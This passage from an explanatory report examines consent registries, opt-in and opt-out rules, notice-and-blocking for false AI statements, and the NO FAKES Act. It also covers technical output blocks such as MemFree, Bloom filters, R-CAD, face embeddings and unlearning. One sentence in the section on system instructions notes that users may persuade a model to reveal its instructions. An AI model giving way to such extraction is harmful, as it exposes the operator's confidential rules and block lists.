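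CAA's phrase "documented consent" assumes that there is somewhere to document it. One candidate is the Human Consent Registry, a free public service that opened on June 23, 2026 with an event at the European Parliament. Its operator, a nonprofit whose founders include the actor Cate Blanchett, was then called RSL Media and is now the Human Consent Foundation. Registrants choose one of three settings for AI systems' use of their identity:

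- **Allowed**: the use is approved.
- **Allowed with terms**: the use is subject to conditions such as permission, credit, payment or limits.
- **Prohibited**: the use is not allowed.

"Identity" covers a person's name, image, likeness, voice and movement. The operator planned to add creative works, characters and trademarks later. The registry turns each choice into a signal that software can read, and AI companies are supposed to check it before using the person's identity.

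Registrants must verify their identity, but RSL Media's *Actor and Producer Cate Blanchett and EU Parliament Member Eva Maydell Launch* (2026) does not give the method. Gizmodo's *Cate Blanchett Launches ‘Human Consent Registry’ to Help Protect Your Likeness* describes a form, open to people in the United States and the EU, with fields for a name, a profession and identifying links such as a website or social media account. Those details would help to distinguish people with the same name, which OpenAI's filter for "David Mayer" could not do. On their own they are weak proof of identity, because an impostor could copy them from a public profile. People with an agent or a guild can register through an approved representative, who presumably knows them.

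No AI developer appears to have publicly agreed to obey the registry. The supporters named on Human Consent Foundation's *Protect Human Creativity* are CAA, the Music Artists Coalition and well-known people in film, including Meryl Streep and Tom Hanks. The co-head of Flawless, which makes AI tools for film, praised the registry in the launch announcement but did not commit the company to checking it. The law firm Venable expects responsible developers to check it voluntarily to protect their reputations. But Venable's *A New Framework for AI Permissions in Entertainment* (2026) leaves open whether the major developers will adopt it, and notes that the registry gives people no new right to sue a company that ignores it.

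For now, an entry is mainly evidence. Newman (2026), in *Actor Blanchett urges use of consent registry in EU*, writes that the registry's timestamped records could help a regulator or claimant show what someone had consented to. A developer would find it harder to claim it didn't know about a refusal that had been public for a year.

A registry like this can also work with either default. A developer that prefers opt-out would block only people marked "prohibited", while one that prefers opt-in would block everyone not marked "allowed". The registry can therefore reduce the number of forms a person fills in, but it may not protect anyone who has never heard of it. Even that reduction depends on developers choosing the same registry, and Venable lists at least five competing schemes for expressing permissions about AI.

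### The case against opt-out

Rights holders start from copyright law, which normally requires a user to get permission first unless an exception such as fair use applies. In *Why AI Opt-Out Systems Don’t Work*, the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, accuses AI companies of trying to reverse that rule for their own convenience. It says that nobody can keep track of every AI system's opt-out procedure, and that individual artists suffer most because they lack the time and technical staff. It cites Ed Newton-Rex, a former Stability AI executive, who argues that companies choose opt-out because most people will fail to use it.

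The Alliance wrote mainly about training, and some of its points don't apply to a block list. It complains, for example, that opting out is useless once a company has trained a model on a work, but an output filter can still stop that model from producing a character from the work. It also objects that owners cannot attach an opt-out signal to every copy of a song on the internet, but a block list needs only one good description of the song.

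Its point about the burden on owners applies fully to outputs, as Sora illustrates. Its criticism that a yes-or-no system leaves no room to negotiate also applies, and Altman's "granular control" and the registry's middle setting are both attempts to fix this.

The Alliance also argues that opt-out laws risk breaching the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, which bars countries from making copyright depend on formalities. This objection applies to legislation rather than to a developer's own opt-out form, which cannot remove anyone's copyright. An illustrator who never filled in the form may still sue, so developers who rely on opt-out keep a legal risk that they might have avoided by asking permission.

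The DMCA already makes copyright owners search for infringing copies and complain about them, and defenders of opt-out could cite it as a precedent. But that law shields companies that host other people's files, whereas Sora generated the videos of SpongeBob itself.

### The case against opt-in

In arguing for leaving characters available, Altman said many owners were "very excited" about a new kind of "interactive fan fiction" and expected to gain from it. Jackson counts playing with favourite characters among Sora's most popular uses. Altman also observed that people were making many videos for very small audiences. A child's birthday video starring Pikachu is unlikely to cost Nintendo a sale, yet under opt-in the family can't make it until Nintendo and OpenAI reach an agreement.

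An opt-in rule restricts parody more, because its targets have a reason to refuse. The rap group 2 Live Crew asked for permission to parody Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman" and released the song even though the publisher refused. In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music* (1994), the US Supreme Court held that even a commercial parody can be fair use. An opt-in generator would not have produced the song without the publisher's consent. Similarly, a politician could block a satirical video by withholding consent, even though a cartoonist would be free to draw the same satire.

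A general opt-in rule would make no sense for news, because a chatbot that needed permission to discuss a living person could not summarise a corruption trial unless the defendant agreed. Newspapers have never needed such permission, and even strong supporters of consent are mostly concerned with imitations of people rather than factual statements about them. An operator can therefore require permission for realistic video of living people but let them opt out of text about them. Satirical video would still need an exception, and somebody would have to decide what counts as satire.

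Opt-in also protects less than it seems to. OpenAI promised to block "well-known" characters, presumably because its staff and filters could recognise them. An obscure web comic has the same copyright as *SpongeBob*, but a filter built without examples of its hero can't recognise the character. The comic's author may have to send in a description, just as under opt-out. Permission also isn't always freely given. Venable warns that studios and other powerful companies could make broad AI permissions a condition of work, so an actor might be listed as "allowed" only because refusing would have meant losing the job.

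Orphan works are still in copyright but have no traceable owner, such as a photograph by an unknown studio or a comic from a publisher that closed decades ago. An opt-out rule keeps them available unless an heir turns up and objects, while a strict opt-in rule blocks them until the copyright expires, because nobody can give permission. EU law offers a partial model by letting libraries, museums and archives put orphan works online after a diligent search for the owner. A developer could add a work to its permitted list after a similar search, but somebody would have to pay for the search, and users who want an old photograph animated are unlikely to.

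## Deciding what an entry must state and prove

A host that receives a DMCA notice acts on signed assertions without asking for proof, which is tolerable partly because the person who posted the file can object. A chatbot's answer has no poster to object, so an operator that accepted assertions alone would seldom learn which were unfounded, and it therefore has to ask for evidence before it blocks anything.

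The more an entry would block, the more evidence it should require. A mistaken entry that blocks one sentence harms users very little, but one that blocks a whole name or face could affect thousands of harmless answers. In most cases the registrant should also supply an output and the prompt that led to it, because without them the reviewer can't tell whether the model produces the material at all.

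### What a reviewer can check in minutes

| Claim | What the registrant should send | What a reviewer can check in minutes | What may need a court or regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied text | The original, the output and the prompt | How much of the text matches, and whether the model repeats it | Who owns the text; whether a quotation is lawful |
| Character | Pictures, names and the date of first publication | Whether the output shows the same character | Whether copyright protects the character; how close a lookalike may come |
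| Likeness | Proof of identity and a reference picture or recording | Whether a realistic output looks or sounds like the person | What a disputed contract allows; whether a satire is lawful |
| False statement about a person | The exact statement and the evidence against it | Whether the sources cited exist and support the statement | Which of two conflicting accounts is true |
| Personal data | Proof of identity, the data and the reason for objecting | Whether the output contains the data and whether it belongs to the registrant | Whether the public interest outweighs privacy |

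Copied text is the easiest to check, because software can compare an output with the original in seconds. But if a user pasted in a song and asked for it back, the output is not evidence that the model had memorised it. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, the German music rights society, over nine songs whose lyrics ChatGPT had reproduced in response to simple prompts. A reviewer can therefore approve a block on whole verses fairly quickly. Whether a critic may quote two lines is a legal judgement, so the entry should not block short quotations.

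Entries for characters are harder to justify because US copyright protects only some characters. In *DC Comics v. Towle* (2015), a case about replicas of the Batmobile, a federal appeals court asked whether a character has physical as well as conceptual qualities, stays recognisable wherever it appears and is especially distinctive. SpongeBob would pass easily, but a detective in a trench coat might not. The entry also has to say which version of the character it covers. The Mickey Mouse of the 1928 film *Steamboat Willie* entered the US public domain in January 2024, while later versions remained in copyright.

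When an entry covers a person's likeness, the difficult question is usually whether that person gave permission. A reviewer can compare a face in a video with a verified photograph, but if an actor objects and a studio produces a signed release, a court may have to decide what the release covers.

Personal data may be accurate, so proof of falsity is often irrelevant. A private person's home address is an easier case than a politician's old conviction. For complaints about accuracy, the EU's highest court set a sensible standard for search engines in *TU and RE v Google* (2022). The applicant must show that the information is manifestly inaccurate, but need only supply evidence they could reasonably be expected to find. They don't have to win a case against the publisher first. The search engine doesn't have to investigate, and if the evidence is unclear it may refuse the request, in which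 case the applicant can go to a regulator or a court. A developer could use the same standard for a chatbot.

### Volokh's table of false assertions

The most detailed proposal for false statements came in 2023 from the American law professor Eugene Volokh, in *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*. His example is a man he calls R.R., whom a chatbot had linked to a federal crime, with quotations that the publications it named had never printed. Volokh's notice-and-blocking procedure would work like this:

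1. R.R. tells the company that the quotations are invented and that there is no record of a federal prosecution.
2. An employee checks with a Google search and a search of a news database.
3. The employee adds the false assertion to a table. An output filter then removes anything that matches the table, so the company doesn't have to change the model.
4. If the company fails to do this fairly promptly and the chatbot repeats the assertion, the company is now acting with knowledge that it is false, or with reckless disregard for whether it is.

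The last step has legal force because, under US defamation law, a public figure has to prove "actual malice", which means knowledge of falsity or reckless disregard for the truth. A company designing a chatbot is very unlikely to know that the chatbot will invent a crime for a particular person, but it does know once R.R. has written in. Volokh compares the company to a bookshop, which can be liable for a libellous book after someone has pointed out the libel. He also cites *Harte-Hanks v. Connaughton* (1989), in which the Supreme Court upheld a finding of actual malice against a newspaper whose staff had not listened to tapes that might have cleared the man they accused.

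Volokh concedes that the filter might block harmless mentions of R.R. and might miss the same accusation in different words. It would need to be more sophisticated than a search for R.R.'s name near a particular quotation. He thinks the law should demand only reasonable steps, and that a company claiming even those are impossible should have to prove it. He is not much troubled by users who deliberately trick the filter, because the damage comes mainly from people who look R.R. up in good faith, and someone who has worked to extract a libel will probably distrust it.

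He also leaves out genuine disputes. If a credible source has made an allegation and the chatbot reports it accurately, Volokh is inclined to think the company shouldn't have to investigate just because the subject denies it. This exclusion makes the procedure workable because the reviewer only has to check whether any source supports the chatbot's statement, which is much easier than finding out whether the source is right. The same check catches distortions. If a newspaper reported that a man was charged and the chatbot says he was convicted, the reviewer needs only the newspaper to see the error.

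A search that finds nothing is weak evidence when the relevant court keeps its records on paper or in a language the reviewer can't read, so a dishonest registrant could use the procedure to hide a real conviction. In such cases the reviewer might ask for a certificate from the court. The comparison with newspapers is also hard to reconcile with the exclusion for disputes, since a reporter who receives a plausible denial is supposed to look into it. Volokh's answer seems to be that a chatbot company should do basic checks but not a reporter's full job. Volokh reports in *Prof. John Goldberg (Harvard) on "Large Libel Models"* that Goldberg, an expert on tort law, found most of the analysis persuasive but considered the prospects for liability "in some ways less grim".

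Under this proposal, unlike OpenAI's name filter, Hood could have stopped the false claim about prison and remained in ChatGPT's answers as a whistleblower.

### Whether notice has mattered in court

The first major US ruling on defamation by AI went against the person defamed. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, the journalist Frederick Riehl had asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit about firearms. After several failed attempts, it invented an accusation that the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled money. In May 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) describes three independent grounds for the ruling.

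The first reason was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) cites ChatGPT's warnings about inaccuracy and Riehl's admission that he had not believed the output. The second reason concerned fault. The ABA Journal reported the judge's view that a publisher isn't negligent merely because it knows it can make a mistake. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (Goldman, 2025) notes that an expert for OpenAI had called its precautions industry-leading and that Walters offered no expert to contradict him. The third reason concerned damage, because Walters conceded that he had suffered no actual loss.

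The court directly addressed notice only on punitive damages, which Walters could not get because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction or retraction. The lack of notice also weakened his case on fault, since he had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known the output would probably be false. The ruling therefore doesn't decide what happens when a company receives a clear complaint and ignores it.

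A Delaware case against Google comes closer. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist and film-maker, complained publicly in December 2023 that Google's chatbot Bard was linking him to a white supremacist. A Google employee corresponded with him, but wrote in February 2024 that she had been unable to help him and had resigned. In July and August 2025 he sent two written complaints, which reached Google's legal department. He then sued over 22 outputs from the following two months, including invented accusations of sexual assault and an invented criminal record. Google does not argue that any of them are true. When Starbuck filed the suit, Volokh (2025) wrote that continuing to publish after actual notice might be enough to show actual malice.

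In July 2026 Judge Adams refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026). Google argued that Starbuck had not shown what his complaints said, had sent them to lawyers rather than to the people responsible for the software, and had not explained how Google could have fixed the problem. The judge held that Starbuck didn't have to resolve these issues yet. It was possible that the complaints identified the same 22 statements and reached the right people, and that those people did nothing. The judge distinguished *Walters* because that court ruled after the parties had gathered evidence, and because Starbuck, unlike Walters, alleged that he had warned the company beforehand.

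At this stage, Delaware courts ask only whether a claim could conceivably succeed. The judge even accepted as possible Gemini's "admission" that it had given 2,843,917 users false information about Starbuck. To win, Starbuck will need clear and convincing evidence that the individuals responsible at Google had the required state of mind. A complaint that quotes each false statement, with a record of who read it and when, would help him much more than a general complaint of defamation.

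The Starbuck case also exposes a gap in Volokh's table, because the false outputs kept changing. In August Google's AI falsely associated Starbuck with the January 6 riot at the US Capitol, and in October it invented a shooting. A table listing August's accusations would not have stopped the shooting story, and an operator who knows about one falsehood doesn't obviously know about the next. After several different fabrications about the same person, an operator could reasonably widen the entry to stop the model from accusing that person of any crime unless it can link to a source that supports the accusation. The wider entry would block more outputs, so it should require proof of a pattern.

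Private people and companies need notice less, because they can often win by proving negligence. UK Human Rights Blog's *AI liability in defamation Part 1* (2025) describes the suit by Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota. Customers cancelled contracts after Google's AI falsely told them that the firm had settled a lawsuit over deceptive sales practices. Wolf River can point to lost business, which Walters could not. The same article reports that, as of November 2025, no UK court had ruled on a libel claim over AI output.

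In Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* (2025), two lawyers at White & Case note that most of the US suits have ended in dismissal or a quiet settlement. They predict that courts will treat inaction after notice as evidence of reckless disregard, and advise companies to set up a process for investigating complaints quickly. *Starbuck* is consistent with that prediction but does not yet confirm it.

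### The NO FAKES Act

The main US proposal on likenesses is the NO FAKES Act of 2026, which would give everyone a federal right to control realistic digital copies of their voice and appearance. The bill defines a digital replica as a new, computer-generated and "highly realistic" representation that people can readily identify as a particular individual, so a rough cartoon of a senator would not count.

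Under the version that the Senate Judiciary Committee sent to the full Senate, the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), a valid notice to an online service must contain:

- the signature of the right holder, an authorised representative or someone else entitled to sue, such as a singer's record company;
- the name of the person whose voice or appearance is at issue;
- the material complained of, with enough information to find it;
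- contact details;
- a statement of good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised and that none of the bill's exclusions apply;
- a statement of authority under penalty of perjury, if the sender is acting for the right holder.

A complaint about a link must also identify the link. The bill adds penalties for false notices and a counter-notice procedure.

The exclusions cover news and sports reports in which the replica is relevant to the subject. They also cover documentaries and biographical works, including partly fictionalised ones, unless the work gives a false impression that the person really took part. Commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody are excluded if they are consistent with the public interest, and so are fleeting uses. None of these exclusions protects a replica in sexually explicit material. The sender only has to state a belief that the exclusions do not apply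 and need not explain why a video isn't parody.

After a notice, a site that mainly hosts users' uploads must remove the item and any later upload with the same digital fingerprint. The bill defines a fingerprint as an identifier, such as a hash, that makes a false match practically impossible. The fingerprint identifies the file but not its context, so it still matches if someone reposts the same clip with a caption exposing it as fake. It doesn't match a new video of the same actor, because that is a different file.

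#### Whether it reaches general-purpose generators

The bill would not let an actor add an entry to the block list of an ordinary image or video generator. It protects the maker of a tool from liability for the replicas that users create with it, unless the tool meets at least one of these tests:

- its primary purpose is to produce unauthorised replicas of specifically identified people;
- it has only limited commercial use apart from that;
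- its maker markets it for that purpose, or knowingly works with somebody who does.

An app built to imitate one pop star would fail the first test. A general video model like Sora 2 would normally pass all three, because people use it for many other things. But a general product could still fail the marketing test if its maker advertised it as a way to create unauthorised videos of a named celebrity.

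Sora's app let users share clips in a public feed, and a similar app might count as a site that mainly hosts users' material. An actor could then have a clip and its exact copies removed from the feed, but the model could produce another one a minute later. The bill's notice system is an even worse fit for a chatbot that shows its answers only to the person who asked, because the system covers material at a location that someone else can find.

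The bill would have the Copyright Office keep a public directory of rights in dead people's likenesses, which developers could use for block lists. The right would last ten years after death, and heirs still using the likeness could renew it for five years at a time, up to 70 years after death. If the person died ten or more years before the bill became law, the heirs would have 90 days after it took effect to register, and would have to prove recent use. An entry for Martin Luther King Jr., who died in 1968, could therefore last until 2038 at the latest.

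#### Its progress in the Senate

Senators reintroduced the NO FAKES Act on May 20, 2026. Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026) counts this as the fourth version in about three years and considers the counter-notice procedure the biggest change. The Electronic Frontier Foundation still opposed the bill. Trendacosta's *Tell Congress* (2026) argued that it would add "another layer of internet censorship" instead of dealing with the real privacy harms of AI replicas.

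The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the NO FAKES Act on June 18, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage* (McDermott, 2026) reports that the vote was unanimous. Marsha Blackburn, one of the bill's Republican sponsors, tried to get it through the Senate on September 30, but Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz, also a Republican, blocked it single-handedly, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026).

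### The EU's code of practice

The EU comes closer to requiring a complaints channel for the models themselves, though only for copyright. In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice to help developers of general-purpose AI comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

Developers that accept the copyright chapter promise to use appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards against outputs that reproduce protected training material in an infringing way. They must also forbid infringing uses in their terms, though for open-source models a warning in the documentation is enough. These duties apply whether a developer runs the model in its own product or supplies it to another company.

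The developers must also name a contact point for rights holders and accept electronic complaints about breaches of the chapter's commitments. Collecting societies such as GEMA can complain on their members' behalf. A complaint must be precise and include adequate evidence. The developer must then handle it diligently, without arbitrariness and within a reasonable time, unless it is plainly unfounded or repeats one the developer has already answered.

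A songwriter could therefore report that a model reproduces her lyrics and expect the developer to deal with the complaint, but not insist on a particular block. The code sets no deadline in days and no standard form. It doesn't cover false accusations, faces or personal data, although the GDPR gives people separate rights over much of that.

### A model entry, worked through

None of these schemes has a complete form for a block-list entry. The NO FAKES notice, for example, has no field for an expiry date or for what should stay available, because it covers items at known addresses. The entry below combines their useful parts for one complaint, whose people, places and events are all invented.

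Dervla Quennington is a structural engineer in Cork. After a footbridge at Ballymarra collapsed in 2019, she gave expert evidence to the inquiry. A chatbot now tells people that her professional body struck her off for approving the bridge's design.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Registrant | Dervla Quennington, acting for herself. The operator checked her passport. |
| Person meant | The engineer in Cork, with her professional registration number. Not the Canadian cellist of the same name. |
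| Output | "Quennington was struck off in 2020 for approving the Ballymarra footbridge." |
| How to reproduce it | Ask "Who is Dervla Quennington?" The statement appeared in seven of ten new chats on November 9, 2026. |
| Evidence | A letter from her professional body confirming unbroken registration and no disciplinary findings; the inquiry report, which names a different designer. |
| Reviewer's checks | The professional body confirmed the letter. The newspaper article that the chatbot cited does not exist in the paper's archive. |
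| Scope | Any statement, in any language, that a court or professional body punished her over the bridge. |
| Exceptions | Her evidence to the inquiry; the collapse and the real designer; other people with her name; reports about the chatbot's error; text that a user supplies for translation or editing. |
| Part refused | She also asked the operator to block a newspaper column that called her evidence evasive. The column is real and the chatbot summarises it accurately. |
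| Countries | All. |
| Start and expiry | November 16, 2026 to November 16, 2027. She may renew it if the model still makes the claim without the filter. |
| Early end | The operator suspends the entry if a reliable source reports a real disciplinary finding. |
| Declaration | She signed a statement that the information is true and complete to the best of her knowledge. |

A reviewer could approve this entry in an afternoon, mostly spent waiting for the professional body to reply. The refused part falls under Volokh's exclusion because the claim that her evidence was evasive is an opinion from a real source, which she can dispute with the newspaper.

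The expiry date guards against two problems. A newer model may no longer make the mistake, in which case the entry can only do harm. And if Quennington really were struck off in 2028, a permanent entry would hide a fact her clients need to know.

Her entry applies everywhere because the statement is false everywhere. For other claims, the country field may need to be narrower. A song may be in copyright in France but not in Canada, so its entry should list the countries where it applies, with an expiry date for each. The EU's highest court held in *Google v CNIL* (2019) that EU privacy law does not oblige a search engine to remove results worldwide. A developer could likewise limit entries requested under that law to users in the EU.

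## Turning an entry into a working block

A human reviewer can tell what to block from Dervla Quennington's invented entry, but software needs something more definite, either a test to run on every answer or a change to the model itself. The developer can add instructions before the conversation starts, steer the model's choice of words as it writes, check the output afterwards, or retrain the model. Each method works for some kinds of entry and fails for others, so a developer with a varied block list will need several.

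### Matching words and word sequences

OpenAI's filter for "David Mayer" was a word match. Such filters usually ignore capitalization and extra spaces when searching for the listed string. Matching is fast, takes little compute, and suits entries where the string itself is harmful, such as a private phone number or a leaked password. It works poorly for entries meant to stop accusations, as the block on Brian Hood's name illustrates.

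Longer texts need a different test, since a model may reproduce two pages of a novel without reproducing the rest. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, introduced a method called MemFree. It relies on the fact that a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time:

1. The developer cuts the listed text into overlapping sequences of a fixed length, such as six or ten tokens, and stores them.
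2. Whenever the model proposes a token, the software joins it to the tokens just before it and looks up the resulting sequence.
3. If the sequence is on the list, the software sets that token's probability to zero and the model picks another.

MemFree diverts the text and lets the answer continue. A simpler filter would reject the whole answer and ask the model to try again, but a model that has memorised a passage thoroughly may keep producing it, and the user would then get no answer.

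The method suits lyrics, poems, articles and passages from books. It is riskier where the listed text states facts, because the model substitutes its next choice, which is often wrong for a date or a dose of medicine. Blocking short sequences catches common phrases that nobody owns, while blocking only long ones lets more copied text through.

A filter that blocks only exact matches misses reworded text. Ippolito and colleagues found that models sometimes reworded blocked text without being prompted to, producing close variants that a reader would recognise as the same text.

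### A Bloom filter, worked through

MemFree has to search its list at every token, and a list covering thousands of books is large. It therefore stores the sequences in a Bloom filter, a compact table of bits. A lookup shows either that a sequence is definitely not on the list or that it probably is.

Suppose a novelist registers a passage containing the sentence "The ferryman kept three brass keys beneath the loose stone by the door." Cut into sequences of six words, its 13 words give eight entries in the table:

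- the ferryman kept three brass keys
- ferryman kept three brass keys beneath
- kept three brass keys beneath the
- and so on, up to "the loose stone by the door".

Every bit in the table starts at 0. Seven hash functions each convert the first sequence into a position in the table, and the software sets the bits at those positions to 1. It then does the same for the other seven sequences.

Later, the model writes "The ferryman kept three brass" and proposes "keys". The software applies the same seven functions to these six words and finds a 1 at every position, so it rejects "keys". The model might write "rings" instead. A single 0 would have proved that the sequence was not on the list.

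A Bloom filter never misses a listed sequence, but it can wrongly match an unlisted one if other sequences happen to have set the same bits. The risk depends on the number of stored sequences (n), bits (m) and hash functions (k). Storing everything means setting a bit kn times. Any particular bit escapes each time with probability 1 − 1/m, so it is still 0 at the end with probability of about e^(-kn/m). A false match requires k bits that are all 1, which gives:

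**(1 - e^(-kn/m))^k**

For a billion sequences, ten billion bits and seven hash functions, kn/m is 0.7 and e^(-0.7) is about 0.497. The chance of a false match is about 0.503 to the seventh power, or 0.8%. The table is 1.25 gigabytes and could cover roughly 10,000 books of 100,000 words each. Seven is the best whole number of functions here, since the ideal is (m/n) ln 2, or about 6.9. The formula gives an average, but *A Model for Learned Bloom Filters and Related Structures* (2018) explains that the real rate is so tightly concentrated around that average that engineers can treat the rate as a constant.

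The software checks a sequence at almost every word, so at a false-match rate of 0.8%, a 500-word answer would contain about four false matches. Doubling the table to 20 billion bits and using 14 functions cuts the rate to about 0.007%. The operator can also ignore isolated matches and act only on runs of overlapping ones. In *Data Portraits* (2023), Marone and Van Durme tested their Bloom filter on new articles from The New York Times. They measured a false-match rate of 0.07%, slightly below the 0.1% they had designed for, and found no runs.

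Real filters can be small. Ippolito and colleagues covered an 800-gigabyte training set with a 1.6-gigabyte filter by storing only sequences that recurred in the set. Storing every sequence of ten tokens would have taken 40.5 gigabytes.

The operator can't delete one entry from a basic Bloom filter, because clearing its bits might also clear bits that other entries use. To remove the novelist's entry when it expires, the operator has to rebuild the table or use a variant that supports deletion. The table also doesn't record which entry caused a match, so the operator needs a separate index to explain a block to a user. Developers can share the table without sending each other the novel, because it doesn't contain the text, but anyone who holds it can still test whether a particular sentence is on the list.

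### Lowering the probability of listed text

Wei, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models*, tested a softer method called R-CAD, short for reversed context-aware decoding. The original technique makes a model rely more heavily on a document in front of it, and R-CAD reverses the effect. The software first searches the block list for a passage close to the user's request. If it finds one, it runs the model twice for each token, once normally and once with the listed passage as context, and combines the results:

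**probability = softmax[(1 + α) × logit(token | x, y) − α × logit(token | c, y)]**

A logit is the raw score that the model assigns to each possible next token, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The user's prompt is x, the answer so far is y, the listed passage is c, and α sets the strength of the correction.

Suppose "keys" normally scores 5 and "rope" scores 4, so the model prefers "keys". With the novelist's passage as context, "keys" rises to 9 and "rope" falls to 3. If α is 1, the corrected score for "keys" is 2 × 5 − 9 = 1, and for "rope" it is 2 × 4 − 3 = 5. In a choice between these two words, the probability of "keys" drops from 73% to about 2%.

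R-CAD suits the same entries as MemFree, but the developer has to keep the full text of each listed work. R-CAD also can't distinguish the author's wording from the facts in the passage, and may suppress both.

### Pictures, faces and meanings

A perceptual hash is designed to stay nearly the same when a picture is resized, compressed or slightly edited, whereas an ordinary hash changes completely if one pixel changes. A typical program shrinks the picture to a small grey version, measures its broad pattern of light and dark, and records each component of the pattern as 1 or 0, depending on whether it is above or below the median. To compare two pictures, it counts the bits that differ and reports a match if the count is no higher than a chosen threshold. PDQ, a perceptual hash that Meta released for public use, produces 256 bits, and a common threshold is 31. Two unrelated pictures differ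 in about 128 bits on average. A higher threshold catches more of the heavily edited copies but also more innocent pictures.

Hash matching works well for known files because every copy of a photograph has nearly the same layout, but a newly generated image has its own. Pictures of SpongeBob asleep on a beach and SpongeBob driving a bus have the same subject, but their hashes may be as far apart as those of two unrelated pictures. Raising the threshold enough to link them would make the filter match almost everything. An image generator can still use hashes to recognise a listed photograph that a user uploads for editing, or one that the model has memorised.

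Recognising a person in a new picture requires an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a face, sentence or other item. Engineers train a face network to produce similar lists for two photographs of the same person. The filter finds each face in the output, computes its embedding and compares it with the one stored for the registrant, usually by the cosine of the angle between them. A score above a threshold counts as a match. This method can enforce likeness entries even when the pose or lighting is new, but it will also catch twins and strong lookalikes, and it can't determine whether the person consented or whether the image is satire. An actor who wants to limit the use of their face also has to let the developer store a biometric record of it.

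Sentence embeddings can catch a paraphrase that shares few words with the original, but they reflect the topic more reliably than the exact claim. "Quennington was struck off over the bridge" and "Quennington was never struck off over the bridge" will probably have similar embeddings, although the block should stop only the false one. For an accusation, embeddings are therefore better for finding answers to examine than for deciding which ones to block.

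### Classifiers and system instructions

A classifier can make that decision. Usually, the developer collects examples of forbidden and permitted output, trains a model to score new output, and blocks anything that scores above a threshold. This suits broad categories with many examples, such as sexual images or dangerous knowledge about weapons, which a later section discusses. A single false accusation provides too few examples to train on. The developer can instead give a general language model the entry's scope and exceptions and ask whether the entry forbids a given answer.

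Running this second model takes time and money, so a sensible filter for Quennington would start with a simple word match. Only answers containing her name or "Ballymarra" would go to the language model, which would check whether they claimed that a court or professional body had punished her. This is probably the closest practical version of Volokh's table of false assertions. It can still make mistakes, especially when an answer quotes the accusation to deny it.

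A developer can write a rule, such as an order not to reproduce song lyrics, into the system instructions, the text that the model receives before every conversation. This needs no extra software, but it suits general rules better than a long list of entries, because every entry takes up space and the model may overlook one among thousands. A user may also persuade the model to reveal its instructions, including the list.

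The wording of an instruction can matter a great deal. Wei and colleagues tested two companies' instructions on DBRX, an open model from Databricks. Microsoft's instruction for Bing Chat worked no better than no instruction, while the one Databricks had written for DBRX helped modestly. The Bing instruction had been the best of six in their main experiments, which used a different model.

### Unlearning

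All these methods leave the unwanted material in the model. Unlearning tries to remove it, or at least to make the model behave as if it had never seen it. The most reliable version is to delete the material from the training data and train a new model, which is usually too expensive to do for each complaint. Cheaper versions adjust the existing model, and Wei and colleagues tested four:

- **Gradient ascent** reverses normal training, changing the model so that it predicts the listed text worse.
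- **Gradient difference** does the same while also training the model to predict a second set of permitted text well.
- **KL minimisation** makes the listed text harder to predict but penalises changes in the model's predictions for permitted text.
- **Preference optimisation** trains the model to reply "I don't know", or something similar, when asked about the listed text.

Unlearning methods can serve a large batch of texts that will stay on the list for years. They fit individual entries poorly, because the developer would have to alter and retest the model whenever an entry arrived or expired. Wei and colleagues estimated that finding good settings took about 30 hours of processor time per method, on a model far smaller than today's leading ones. Unlearning has one advantage for downloadable models, since a user who runs the model at home can leave out the developer's output filter.

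Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) argue in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that people confuse removing information from a model with suppressing it in the output. A developer could delete every copyrighted picture of Spider-Man from the training data, retrain, and still have a model that draws him, because models combine what they learn from other material. A concept like Spider-Man also isn't a discrete item that someone can find and delete. They consider suppression feasible but imperfect, since a developer can't foresee how people will use an output. Their argument is a strong reason not to accept "we deleted the data" as proof that a block works.

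### CoTaEval

Wei and colleagues' study was the first to test whether takedown could work in language models and what side effects it would have. Their test, CoTaEval (Copyright Takedown Evaluation), used 1,000 passages from CNN news articles and 500 from books as the block list. It covered two ways a model might copy them. The model might have memorised the text, which the researchers simulated by training it further on the news articles, or the text might be in the prompt, as when a chatbot has just fetched a web page.

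The researchers gave the model the opening of a passage and compared its continuation with the original on eight measures of similarity. Two measures detected exact matches, five detected near copies, and one used embeddings to detect similar meaning. From these they calculated a win rate, the probability that a method would beat another randomly chosen method on a random passage and measure.

They also tested whether the model retained the facts in the listed articles, because copyright doesn't protect facts. They had it answer questions about news and summarise book chapters. They also measured its general ability with standard tests and timed its output.

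The table shows the results for memorised news, using a version of Meta's Llama 2 with seven billion parameters. Higher numbers are better throughout.

| Method | Win rate against copying | Facts kept from listed articles (out of 100) | Conversation quality (out of 10) | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 19.6% | 40.5 | 4.7 | 1.00 |
| System instruction | 54.1% | 33.4 | 4.4 | 1.00 |
| Random noise in word choice | 28.9% | 3.3 | 3.0 | 0.99 |
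| MemFree | 24.8% | 36.2 | 4.7 | 0.94 |
| R-CAD | 41.7% | 40.5, or 5.7 if it retrieves the article | 4.7 | 0.53 |
| Gradient ascent | 30.3% | 26.9 | 3.3 | 1.00 |
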